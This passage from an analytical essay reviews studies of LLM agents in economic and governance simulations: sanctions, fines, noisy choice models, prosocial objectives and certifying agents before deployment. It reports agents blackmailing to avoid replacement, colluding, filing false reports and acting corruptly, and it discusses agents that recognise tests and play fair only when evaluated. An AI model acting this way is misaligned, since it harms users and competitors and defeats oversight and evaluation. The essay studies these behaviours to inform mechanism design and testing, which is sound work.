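S P and Kumaraguru's figures suggest that the choice of model matters more than the structure of government, although they conclude the reverse for all models except those that are corrupt in every run. Even without Qwen3.5-4B, corruption rates under the socialist template range from 0% to 80% depending on the model, while no model's rate changes by more than 60 points between templates, and three of the five change by only 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than any of the small Qwen models, had the lowest rates in two of the three templates. This is evidence against their suggestion that corruption overwhelms any structure once a model is capable enough.

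The structure seems to matter for GPT-5 Mini, which was most corrupt under central planning, and for Claude, which was most corrupt under separated powers. Formal oversight evidently didn't deter Claude's agents, perhaps because the auditors and courts ran on the same model as the officials they were supposed to check. The federal template also has 28 agents, compared with 21 and 23 in the others, so there are more opportunities for at least one violation.

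The study can't show whether sanctions deter corruption, because its templates differ in many ways at once and none combines a known penalty with a known chance of detection. It reports that light safeguards reduced the risk in some settings, but its table of safeguard tests contains no results.

### Making a sanction stick

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews how human authorities punish collusion and what the equivalents for AI agents might be. Fines can become deductions from an agent's score. A regulator can also take away an agent's tools or communication channels, or exclude it from the market.

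In a 2024 experiment, Chica and colleagues studied pricing programs trained by Q-learning, a method in which a program learns from the rewards its actions bring. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. That result doesn't transfer directly to LLM agents. A Q-learning program updates its estimates after every reward, so a penalty changes the program itself, whereas a fine can affect an LLM agent in a simulation only through its prompt.

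Exclusion is a heavy sanction only if it lasts. In the Cournot market, a five-round suspension costs a firm about $7,200 in equilibrium profits. But Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can relaunch a sanctioned agent with trivial changes and a clean record. If the relaunched agent can enter the market in the next round, the suspension costs at most one round's profit, so the sanction in the deterrence condition is much smaller.

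Authorities can also raise the chance of detection by rewarding confessions. The European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for running a cartel, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion. Idowu and colleagues propose similar immunity for the first AI agent to report a collusive arrangement. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) found that agents can also misuse enforcement systems, for example by filing false reports against competitors.

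### When a fine becomes a price

Evidence from humans shows that a fine can increase the behaviour it penalises, whereas the deterrence condition implies that a fine can only reduce that behaviour or have no effect. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a field experiment at ten day-care centres in Israel. Six of them began to fine parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

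One interpretation is that parents had been punctual out of consideration for the staff, and that the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Economists call this crowding out, because the payment displaces the norm. Samuel Bowles reviews many such experiments in *The Moral Economy* (2016) and argues that incentives and moral motives can't simply be added together. He says a fine can also strengthen a norm, depending on what it conveys about the people who impose it and the behaviour they expect.

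Suppose the risk-neutral agent in the earlier example, which can gain 20 with a detection probability of 0.25, also dislikes breaking the rule as much as losing 22 points. It complies without a fine. A fine of 40 adds an expected cost of 10. If the dislike remains, breaking the rule costs the agent 32 in total and it still complies. If the fine makes the agent see the violation as a purchase and the dislike disappears, it pays an expected 10 for a gain of 20 and breaks the rule. The designer would then need a fine of 80 to restore compliance.

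Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve norms. Parents may not have known what would happen if they were often late until they learned from the fine that the consequence was mild. On this account, even a payoff maximiser could break a rule more often after a designer introduces a small fine.

None of the LLM experiments described here tests for crowding out. *Institutional AI* could hardly have found it, because the written prohibition had so little effect that fines had no working norm to displace. The closest evidence comes from Cobben and colleagues, who found that adding explicit payoffs to their stories lowered the share of socially best outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. Explicit payoffs alone can therefore make some models more self-interested, as one would expect if a fine encouraged an agent to treat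 a rule as a calculation. But this evidence is only suggestive, because none of those scenarios introduced a fine for breaking a norm.

A proper test would begin with agents that follow a rule even though it lowers their payoff, for instance because the prompt mentions a duty to the community. Researchers would then add a fine too small to make compliance profitable and see whether violations rose. The prompts with and without the fine would both have to state exactly what happens to violators, so that agents could not infer from the fine how mild the consequences are. Removing the fine would show whether the effect lasts. Researchers could also delete every mention of the fine from the LLM agents' memories, which was not possible with the parents.

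## What can a designer assume instead of payoff maximisation?

Anyone who sets a fine, a bonus or a catch limit has to assume something about how agents will respond. Payoff maximisation fails in many of the experiments above, but it may still be the right assumption, because the alternatives fail too.

### The case for keeping the assumption

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues that utility maximisation fits trained agents better than it fits people, and also defends it as a deliberate simplification. Economists know that people deviate from it, but it reduces complicated behaviour to a response to incentives, which a designer can calculate and reuse in other settings.

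The paper's goldmine example shows how assuming payoff maximisation helps a designer. An employer cannot see whether a miner works hard. Hard work gives a two-thirds chance of finding gold worth $2,000, and slacking gives a one-third chance. If he finds none, the mine produces $500. A payoff-maximising miner on a fixed wage slacks, so the employer expects $1,000 before wages. With a $100 bonus for finding gold, the miner expects to earn about $33 more by working hard than by slacking. If that is enough to compensate him for the effort, he works hard, and the employer's expected profit after the bonus but before the fixed wage rises to about $1,433.

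Now suppose the miner is an LLM agent. Belotti and colleagues found that promising pay did not change how well models worked. If the agent works hard regardless of pay, the employer could have expected $1,500 without a bonus and wastes $67 by offering one. If the agent slacks regardless of pay, the employer sometimes rewards it for luck and expects $967, less than without a bonus. The calculation helps only if the agent responds to the bonus.

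We can't tell from its training whether it will, because the bonus is only a number in a prompt and may not be anything that training rewarded. The paper itself cites experiments in which agents facing replacement resorted to blackmail, and it treats self-preservation as a goal that nobody had explicitly given them. If training a model towards one objective can leave it with another, we can infer little about what it will maximise in a goldmine from the fact that it was trained.

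I think an agent with an unexpected goal is still a maximiser, as a defender of payoff maximisation could argue, and principal-agent theory exists because workers and employers want different things. But the employer still has to know roughly what the agent wants before choosing the bonus.

Assuming payoff maximisation works best when the game is simple and the prompt makes an agent's own points its only goal. Recent models mostly behaved like payoff maximisers in the one-round games of *CoopEval*, and GPT-5 bid almost exactly its value in ordinary second-price auctions. In other settings, a designer may want to make a weaker assumption.

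### Agents that make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger

One weaker assumption is that agents tend towards the better action but sometimes miss it. In the logit model, the chance of choosing an action is proportional to exp(L × its payoff), where L measures precision. With two actions, the chance of choosing the better one is

1/(1 + exp(−L × payoff gap)).

At L = 0 the agent picks at random, and as L grows its choices approach payoff maximisation. In a quantal response equilibrium, every agent chooses this way and also allows for the others' mistakes.

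In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied agents that chose which team to join for answering questions. They estimated L at about 6.7 for GPT-4 and 4.5 for Llama-3-70B, both models from 2024.

| Payoff gap | GPT-4 picks the better action | Llama-3-70B picks the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66% | 61% |
| 0.3 | 88% | 79% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 90% |

These percentages are only a rough guide. The researchers estimated a threshold for each model, the gap below which its choices became nearly random, and took L to be 1 divided by that threshold. GPT-4's threshold was 0.15, but at that gap the logit formula has it choosing correctly 73% of the time, which is not close to random. The operator also controls part of the noise. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, from 0 to 1 increased the estimated threshold from 0.15 to 0.24, lowering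 L from 6.7 to 4.2.

The model suggests that payments should make the desired action pay clearly more than the alternatives. In the common-pot game with a bonus of 0.8 per point, contributing all 10 points earned a player only 1 point more than contributing nothing. That is enough for a payoff maximiser to contribute everything. But if 20 points count as 1 on the scale for which L is 6.7, the gap is only 0.05, and a noisy agent choosing between all and nothing contributes just 58% of the time. Doubling the bonus to 1.6 widens the gap to 7 points and raises the figure to 91%, at no cost to the designer because the scheme still funds itself.

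L depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. If every payoff is ten times larger, the same L predicts far fewer mistakes. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, selfish agents of this kind should therefore cooperate less as the penalties grow. In Han and colleagues' ten-round games, GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 mostly cooperated more, so a designer shouldn't reuse an estimate of L at a different payoff scale without checking it.

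A deeper problem is that the estimates of L may well mix up noise with a different goal. In one of Guo and colleagues' episodes, a GPT-4 agent working alone joined a team of two, explaining that its mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. The study divides a team's value equally among its members and deducts a coordination cost that rises steeply with size. By that formula, the move cut the agent's payoff from about 0.57 to 0.04. With L at 6.7, a mistake this large should happen about 3% of the time, so the agent was more likely aiming for a well-rounded team. The problem may extend beyond this agent, because the formula makes working alone best for all six agents in the experiment.

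Guo and colleagues put more weight on consistency than on finding the best option. Plain questions produced stable teams in 42% of episodes, and a prompt that took agents through a structured comparison raised this to 73%. The agents' consistency, measured by repeating questions, rose from 0.64 to 0.86. However, "stable" meant that no agent said it wanted to move, so a bad team also counted if its agents reliably preferred it. Consistency helps a designer forecast what a group will do, but it doesn't make the outcome good.

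### Agents that plan only a few rounds ahead

A designer can also assume that an agent finds the best plan for the next few rounds, ignores everything later, and departs from its plan with at most some fixed probability.

In Borah's game, the king can take the remaining $75 for 25 points and end the game, or take $15 for 20 points and let the pool refill. A king who looks one round ahead takes everything, while one who looks two rounds ahead compares 25 points now with 20 now and 25 next round, and holds back. He makes the same comparison every round until the last, so he ends up with the same 245 points as a king who plans all twelve rounds. The o4-mini kings behaved much more like the king who looks one round ahead.

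Some situations require more foresight. In the fishery, where each fisher can take 10 tons a month indefinitely or 60 tons once, restraint yields more only after six months. A fisher who looks three months ahead will empty the lake, even though he is selfish, competent at arithmetic and facing the right long-run incentives. The designer can fix this by imposing the consequence sooner. If a fine worth more than 50 tons is certain to be collected in the same month, it deters even a fisher who looks no further than that month. Such a fisher may not take into account sanctions that arrive several rounds late, as they did in *Institutional AI*.

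The limit on errors lets the designer guarantee a minimum chance that the system survives. Suppose a single overcatch by any of five fishers destroys the lake, and each fisher makes that mistake in at most 1% of months. Twelve months give 60 chances for it to happen, so the lake survives with a probability of at least 40%, even if the fishers' mistakes are related, and at least 54% if they are independent. For a system that one bad action can ruin, this model is more cautious than the logit model, because it allows such a damaging mistake to be as common as any other, while the logit model assumes it is rare.

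Designers need to measure error rates regularly. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) reports a violation parameter for four LLMs, based on 2,500 game instances, and warns that the values will change as developers update the models.

### When the prompt changes the goal

Neither model allows for an agent whose objective depends on what it has just read. In Rehm's fishery, a short note about duty raised agents' approval of their own removal from 34% to 91%. Under the logit model, an agent with fixed payoffs and two options always picks the better one more than half the time. More noise moves that share towards 50% but never below it, so an agent that goes from 34% to 91% must have changed which option it prefers. The designer could fit new payoffs to the votes that follow each note, but those payoffs would not predict the effect of the next note.

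Errors don't explain the change either. If the designer counts every vote for removal as a mistake, the error rate reaches 91%, and a mechanism that allows for that many errors can guarantee almost nothing.

Guo argues that standard truthful auctions fail for agents whose valuations depend on the prompt. The usual proof that honest bidding is best assumes the bidder knows what the item is worth to it. If an agent values an item at $30 under one description and $40 under another, it can bid honestly both times and still misrepresent what the item is worth to its user. A seller who writes the description can exploit this. A simpler format, such as an ascending clock auction, helps an agent act on its valuation but doesn't establish which valuation is right.

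### Agents that care about the total

If incentives can't be relied on, developers could instead change what the agents want. Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, propose building prosocial agents, each of which maximises

own payoff + k × everyone's total payoff, including its own.

They argue that rules alone can't eliminate losses, because no contract can distinguish every situation that matters. If a fine depends on a record, and the record looks the same whether an agent works or shirks, the fine gives the agent no incentive to work. A fine capped below the gain from cheating can't remove the incentive to cheat either.

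From this they derive a theorem that selfish agents fall short of the best total payoff under every available mechanism. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that, under each mechanism, the best outcome is not an equilibrium in some situations that occur with positive probability. The theorem's practical importance therefore depends on how often that assumption holds. In the goldmine the employer couldn't see effort either, yet a bonus for finding gold worked because the results gave evidence of effort.

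A second theorem concerns the individual agents. It covers any game that meets three conditions:

- Switching from defection to cooperation always raises the total payoff, whatever the others do.
- Every player does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
- Defecting always earns a player more than cooperating, whatever the others do.

In such a game, selfish players all defect, although each would earn strictly more if all cooperated, which is also the outcome with the highest total payoff. In one of the paper's scenarios, two retail companies each choose whether to engage their staff over an AI programme or impose it.

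| | Other company engages | Other company imposes |
|---|---|---|
| Company engages | 5, 5 | −5, 9 |
| Company imposes | 9, −5 | 0, 0 |

All three conditions hold here, so the companies get 0 each if both are selfish and 5 each if both engage. The formula gives how prosocial they have to be. If the other company engages, engaging is worth 5 + 10k and imposing 9 + 4k, so engaging is better once k exceeds 2/3. If the other company imposes, engaging is worth −5 + 4k and imposing 0, so k has to exceed 5/4. Between the two thresholds, each company does best by matching the other, so two moderately prosocial companies can still both impose and get 0. Another of the paper's theorems shows that a large enough k makes the best outcome an equilibrium, provided the agents have the information to identify it.

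The theorem on individual gains compares a world where everyone cooperates with one where nobody does, so it doesn't guarantee that a lone prosocial agent will gain.

### How the prosocial agents did in simulations

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. In one set of games, each player chose an action and how much effort to put into it. Contracts could refer to the action but not the effort. The table gives the share of prisoner's dilemmas that reached the highest total payoff, averaged over the five models.

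| Outcomes with the highest total (%) | Told to be selfish | Not told what to value | Told to be prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.0 | 9.2 | 99.5 |
| Agreement without enforcement | 10.4 | 88.7 | 100.0 |
| Enforced contract | 38.9 | 87.3 | 99.9 |

Under enforced contracts, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents was about 60 points. When the researchers removed the hidden effort, the gap fell to 16 points and was no longer statistically significant, as their theory predicts.

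Agents in the middle column, which had no instruction about their motives, came within 13 points of the prosocial agents under an enforced contract, and they did just as well when nothing enforced the agreement. A payoff maximiser would have ignored an unenforced agreement. But the prompt told agents to honour their commitment, so they may have been following instructions rather than acting prosocially.

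The measure also counts a nearly optimal outcome as a failure. Once a contract rules out defection in this game, the best equilibrium for selfish players has one working hard while the other slacks. By the paper's payoffs, that loses only about 4% of what full cooperation adds over mutual defection. The selfish agents did much worse, earning 63% of what prosocial agents earned without a contract, but the unavoidable loss in the theorem does not explain most of that shortfall.

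In the other test, five agents fished a shared pond for up to twelve months. Changing all five from selfish to prosocial raised the total catch by about 120 tons and extended survival by about four months. The maximum sustainable catch was 600 tons in the version with a fixed growth rate. Unenforced agreements added roughly 30 tons, and enforced contracts added nothing. Agents set catch limits too low and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which the contract was wasting fish. A good rule was possible when the growth rate was fixed, so the contracts in that version failed because of poor drafting rather than any limit on what a contract can express.

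I also doubt that this test changed the agents' values. The prosocial prompt told each fisher to maximise the group's catch, and that if a fisher caught 10 fish while the others caught 40, its reward would be 50. A selfish agent that believed this would also protect the pond. The experiment may only show that agents cooperate when the prompt tells them their reward is the group's total catch.

Without such prompts, most of the models showed little concern for the total. Huang and colleagues fitted a logit model with a prosocial weight, k, to games without hidden effort, and the estimated k was close to zero for every model except GPT-4o. A negative weight, which would indicate some spite, would have fit GPT-5.4 Mini's data better, but the fitting procedure didn't allow one.

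### The cost of being trustworthy

One objection is that selfish agents will exploit prosocial ones. In the game between the two companies, an agent with k = 2 engages regardless of what the other does. Against a selfish partner, it gets −5 and the partner gets 9. If half the agents in a market are selfish and pairs form at random, prosocial agents average 0 and selfish ones average 4.5. Selfish agents earn more whatever the proportion of each, so users who pick their agents by results will keep switching to selfish ones.

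Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a single defector can cause a collapse. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's code, or have their prosociality certified, before working together. An agent is easiest to exploit when it puts so much weight on the total payoff that it engages whatever its partner does, so a smaller weight may also help. An agent with k = 1 engages only if it thinks the chance of its partner engaging is above one third, so it can protect itself from a partner it recognises as selfish.

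Another difficulty is deciding whose payoffs belong in the total. Two sellers that each value the other's profit as much as their own will charge the monopoly price, which leaves customers worse off than they would be with selfish sellers.

### Testing agents in economic games

In *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu propose certifying agents before deployment. An evaluator would estimate an agent's preferences from how it plays standard games. For example, the evaluator could use a trust game to check whether the agent returns money entrusted to it, or a repeated pricing game to check whether it drifts towards collusion. The developer could then retrain the agent towards chosen preferences, and the evaluator would validate it in new situations. Developers would give evaluators controlled access to the model but wouldn't have to publish its code or weights.

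The certificate would cover one combination of model version, system prompt, tools, field of use and decision rights, and would lapse when any of these changed. Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to get developers to take part. A certified developer could be presumed not negligent if its agent later caused harm, though a claimant could rebut this presumption. Or the law could require insurance for high-impact systems, and insurers would then probably demand the tests.

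A pass would be evidence about the agent's behaviour within the tested conditions. If 300 cases drawn at random from those conditions produced no violation, the evaluator could be 95% confident that the violation rate was below about 1%. This is more than a designer usually knows about an agent, but a rate near 1% could still mean about 100 violations in 10,000 decisions.

It would be much weaker evidence about conditions outside the test. GPT-5.6 Sol was exactly risk-neutral with tokens but strongly cautious with a pension fund. GPT-6 Astra treated both groups equally until it read a history of favouritism. Either could have passed a test and then behaved differently in use, without any attempt to cheat. Agents that pass separately may also produce bad results when they interact. Chen and colleagues start from the 2010 flash crash, in which interacting automated trading systems produced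 a collapse that none of their designers intended.

They take seriously the risk that a developer could add a layer that recognises a standard game and plays it fairly. They would therefore vary the payoffs and the story, and treat a layer that detects the test as the law treats devices that defeat emissions tests. They also point out that an agent that plays fairly whatever the payoffs reveals that it is cheating. That would catch a crude cheat, but not an agent that recognises the test and responds to the payoffs as the evaluator hopes.

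The proposal's own pilot gives a reason to be careful with fitted preferences. It estimated GPT-4o's aversion to being ahead at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, and described off-the-shelf assistants as "nice but naïve". But the reasoning models in the same games were not at all nice. The Kantian agent also set lower market prices than its utility function implied, so an evaluator who relied on that function would have predicted prices that were too high. A certificate should therefore be based on tests that resemble the actual use, with the fitted preferences as a summary.

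### When the designer cannot choose the agents

The operator of an open marketplace doesn't choose which agents turn up. It can't make them prosocial, and it can require certificates only if it is willing to turn uncertified agents away. In this case, I would still start by assuming that agents are self-interested, but add margins for noise, short planning horizons and some spite.

The table shows how large a fine the operator needs in the game between the two companies, assuming that any company that imposes is certain to be fined in the same round. The noisy agent has L = 6.7, with payoffs scaled so that 9 points count as 1, and the operator wants it to engage at least 90% of the time. The spiteful agent subtracts 0.3 times its rival's payoff from its own. That weight is within the range that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's choices suggested in the points game.

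| Type of agent | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| Selfish and accurate | More than 5 |
| Selfish and noisy | About 8 |
| Spiteful and accurate | More than 7.7 |
| Spiteful and noisy | About 10.7 |

A fine of 11 covers all four, and a strongly prosocial agent would engage without any fine. The drawback of the margin is that noisy agents will sometimes pay a heavy fine for a mistake. A designer would also need to test the numbers with several current models and different prompts, including prompts that make agents hostile.

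A fine won't change the behaviour of an agent whose prompt puts its role above its payoffs. Where the operator can block an action, a hard limit is safer. In the fishery, software that refuses any catch above ten tons keeps the lake full whether the fishers are greedy, confused or loyal to a persona. The operator should calculate that limit itself, because Huang and colleagues' agents set theirs badly. Neither fines nor limits can prevent hidden conduct, such as low effort that leaves no trace in the results, so the operator has to accept some loss from it or admit only tested agents.
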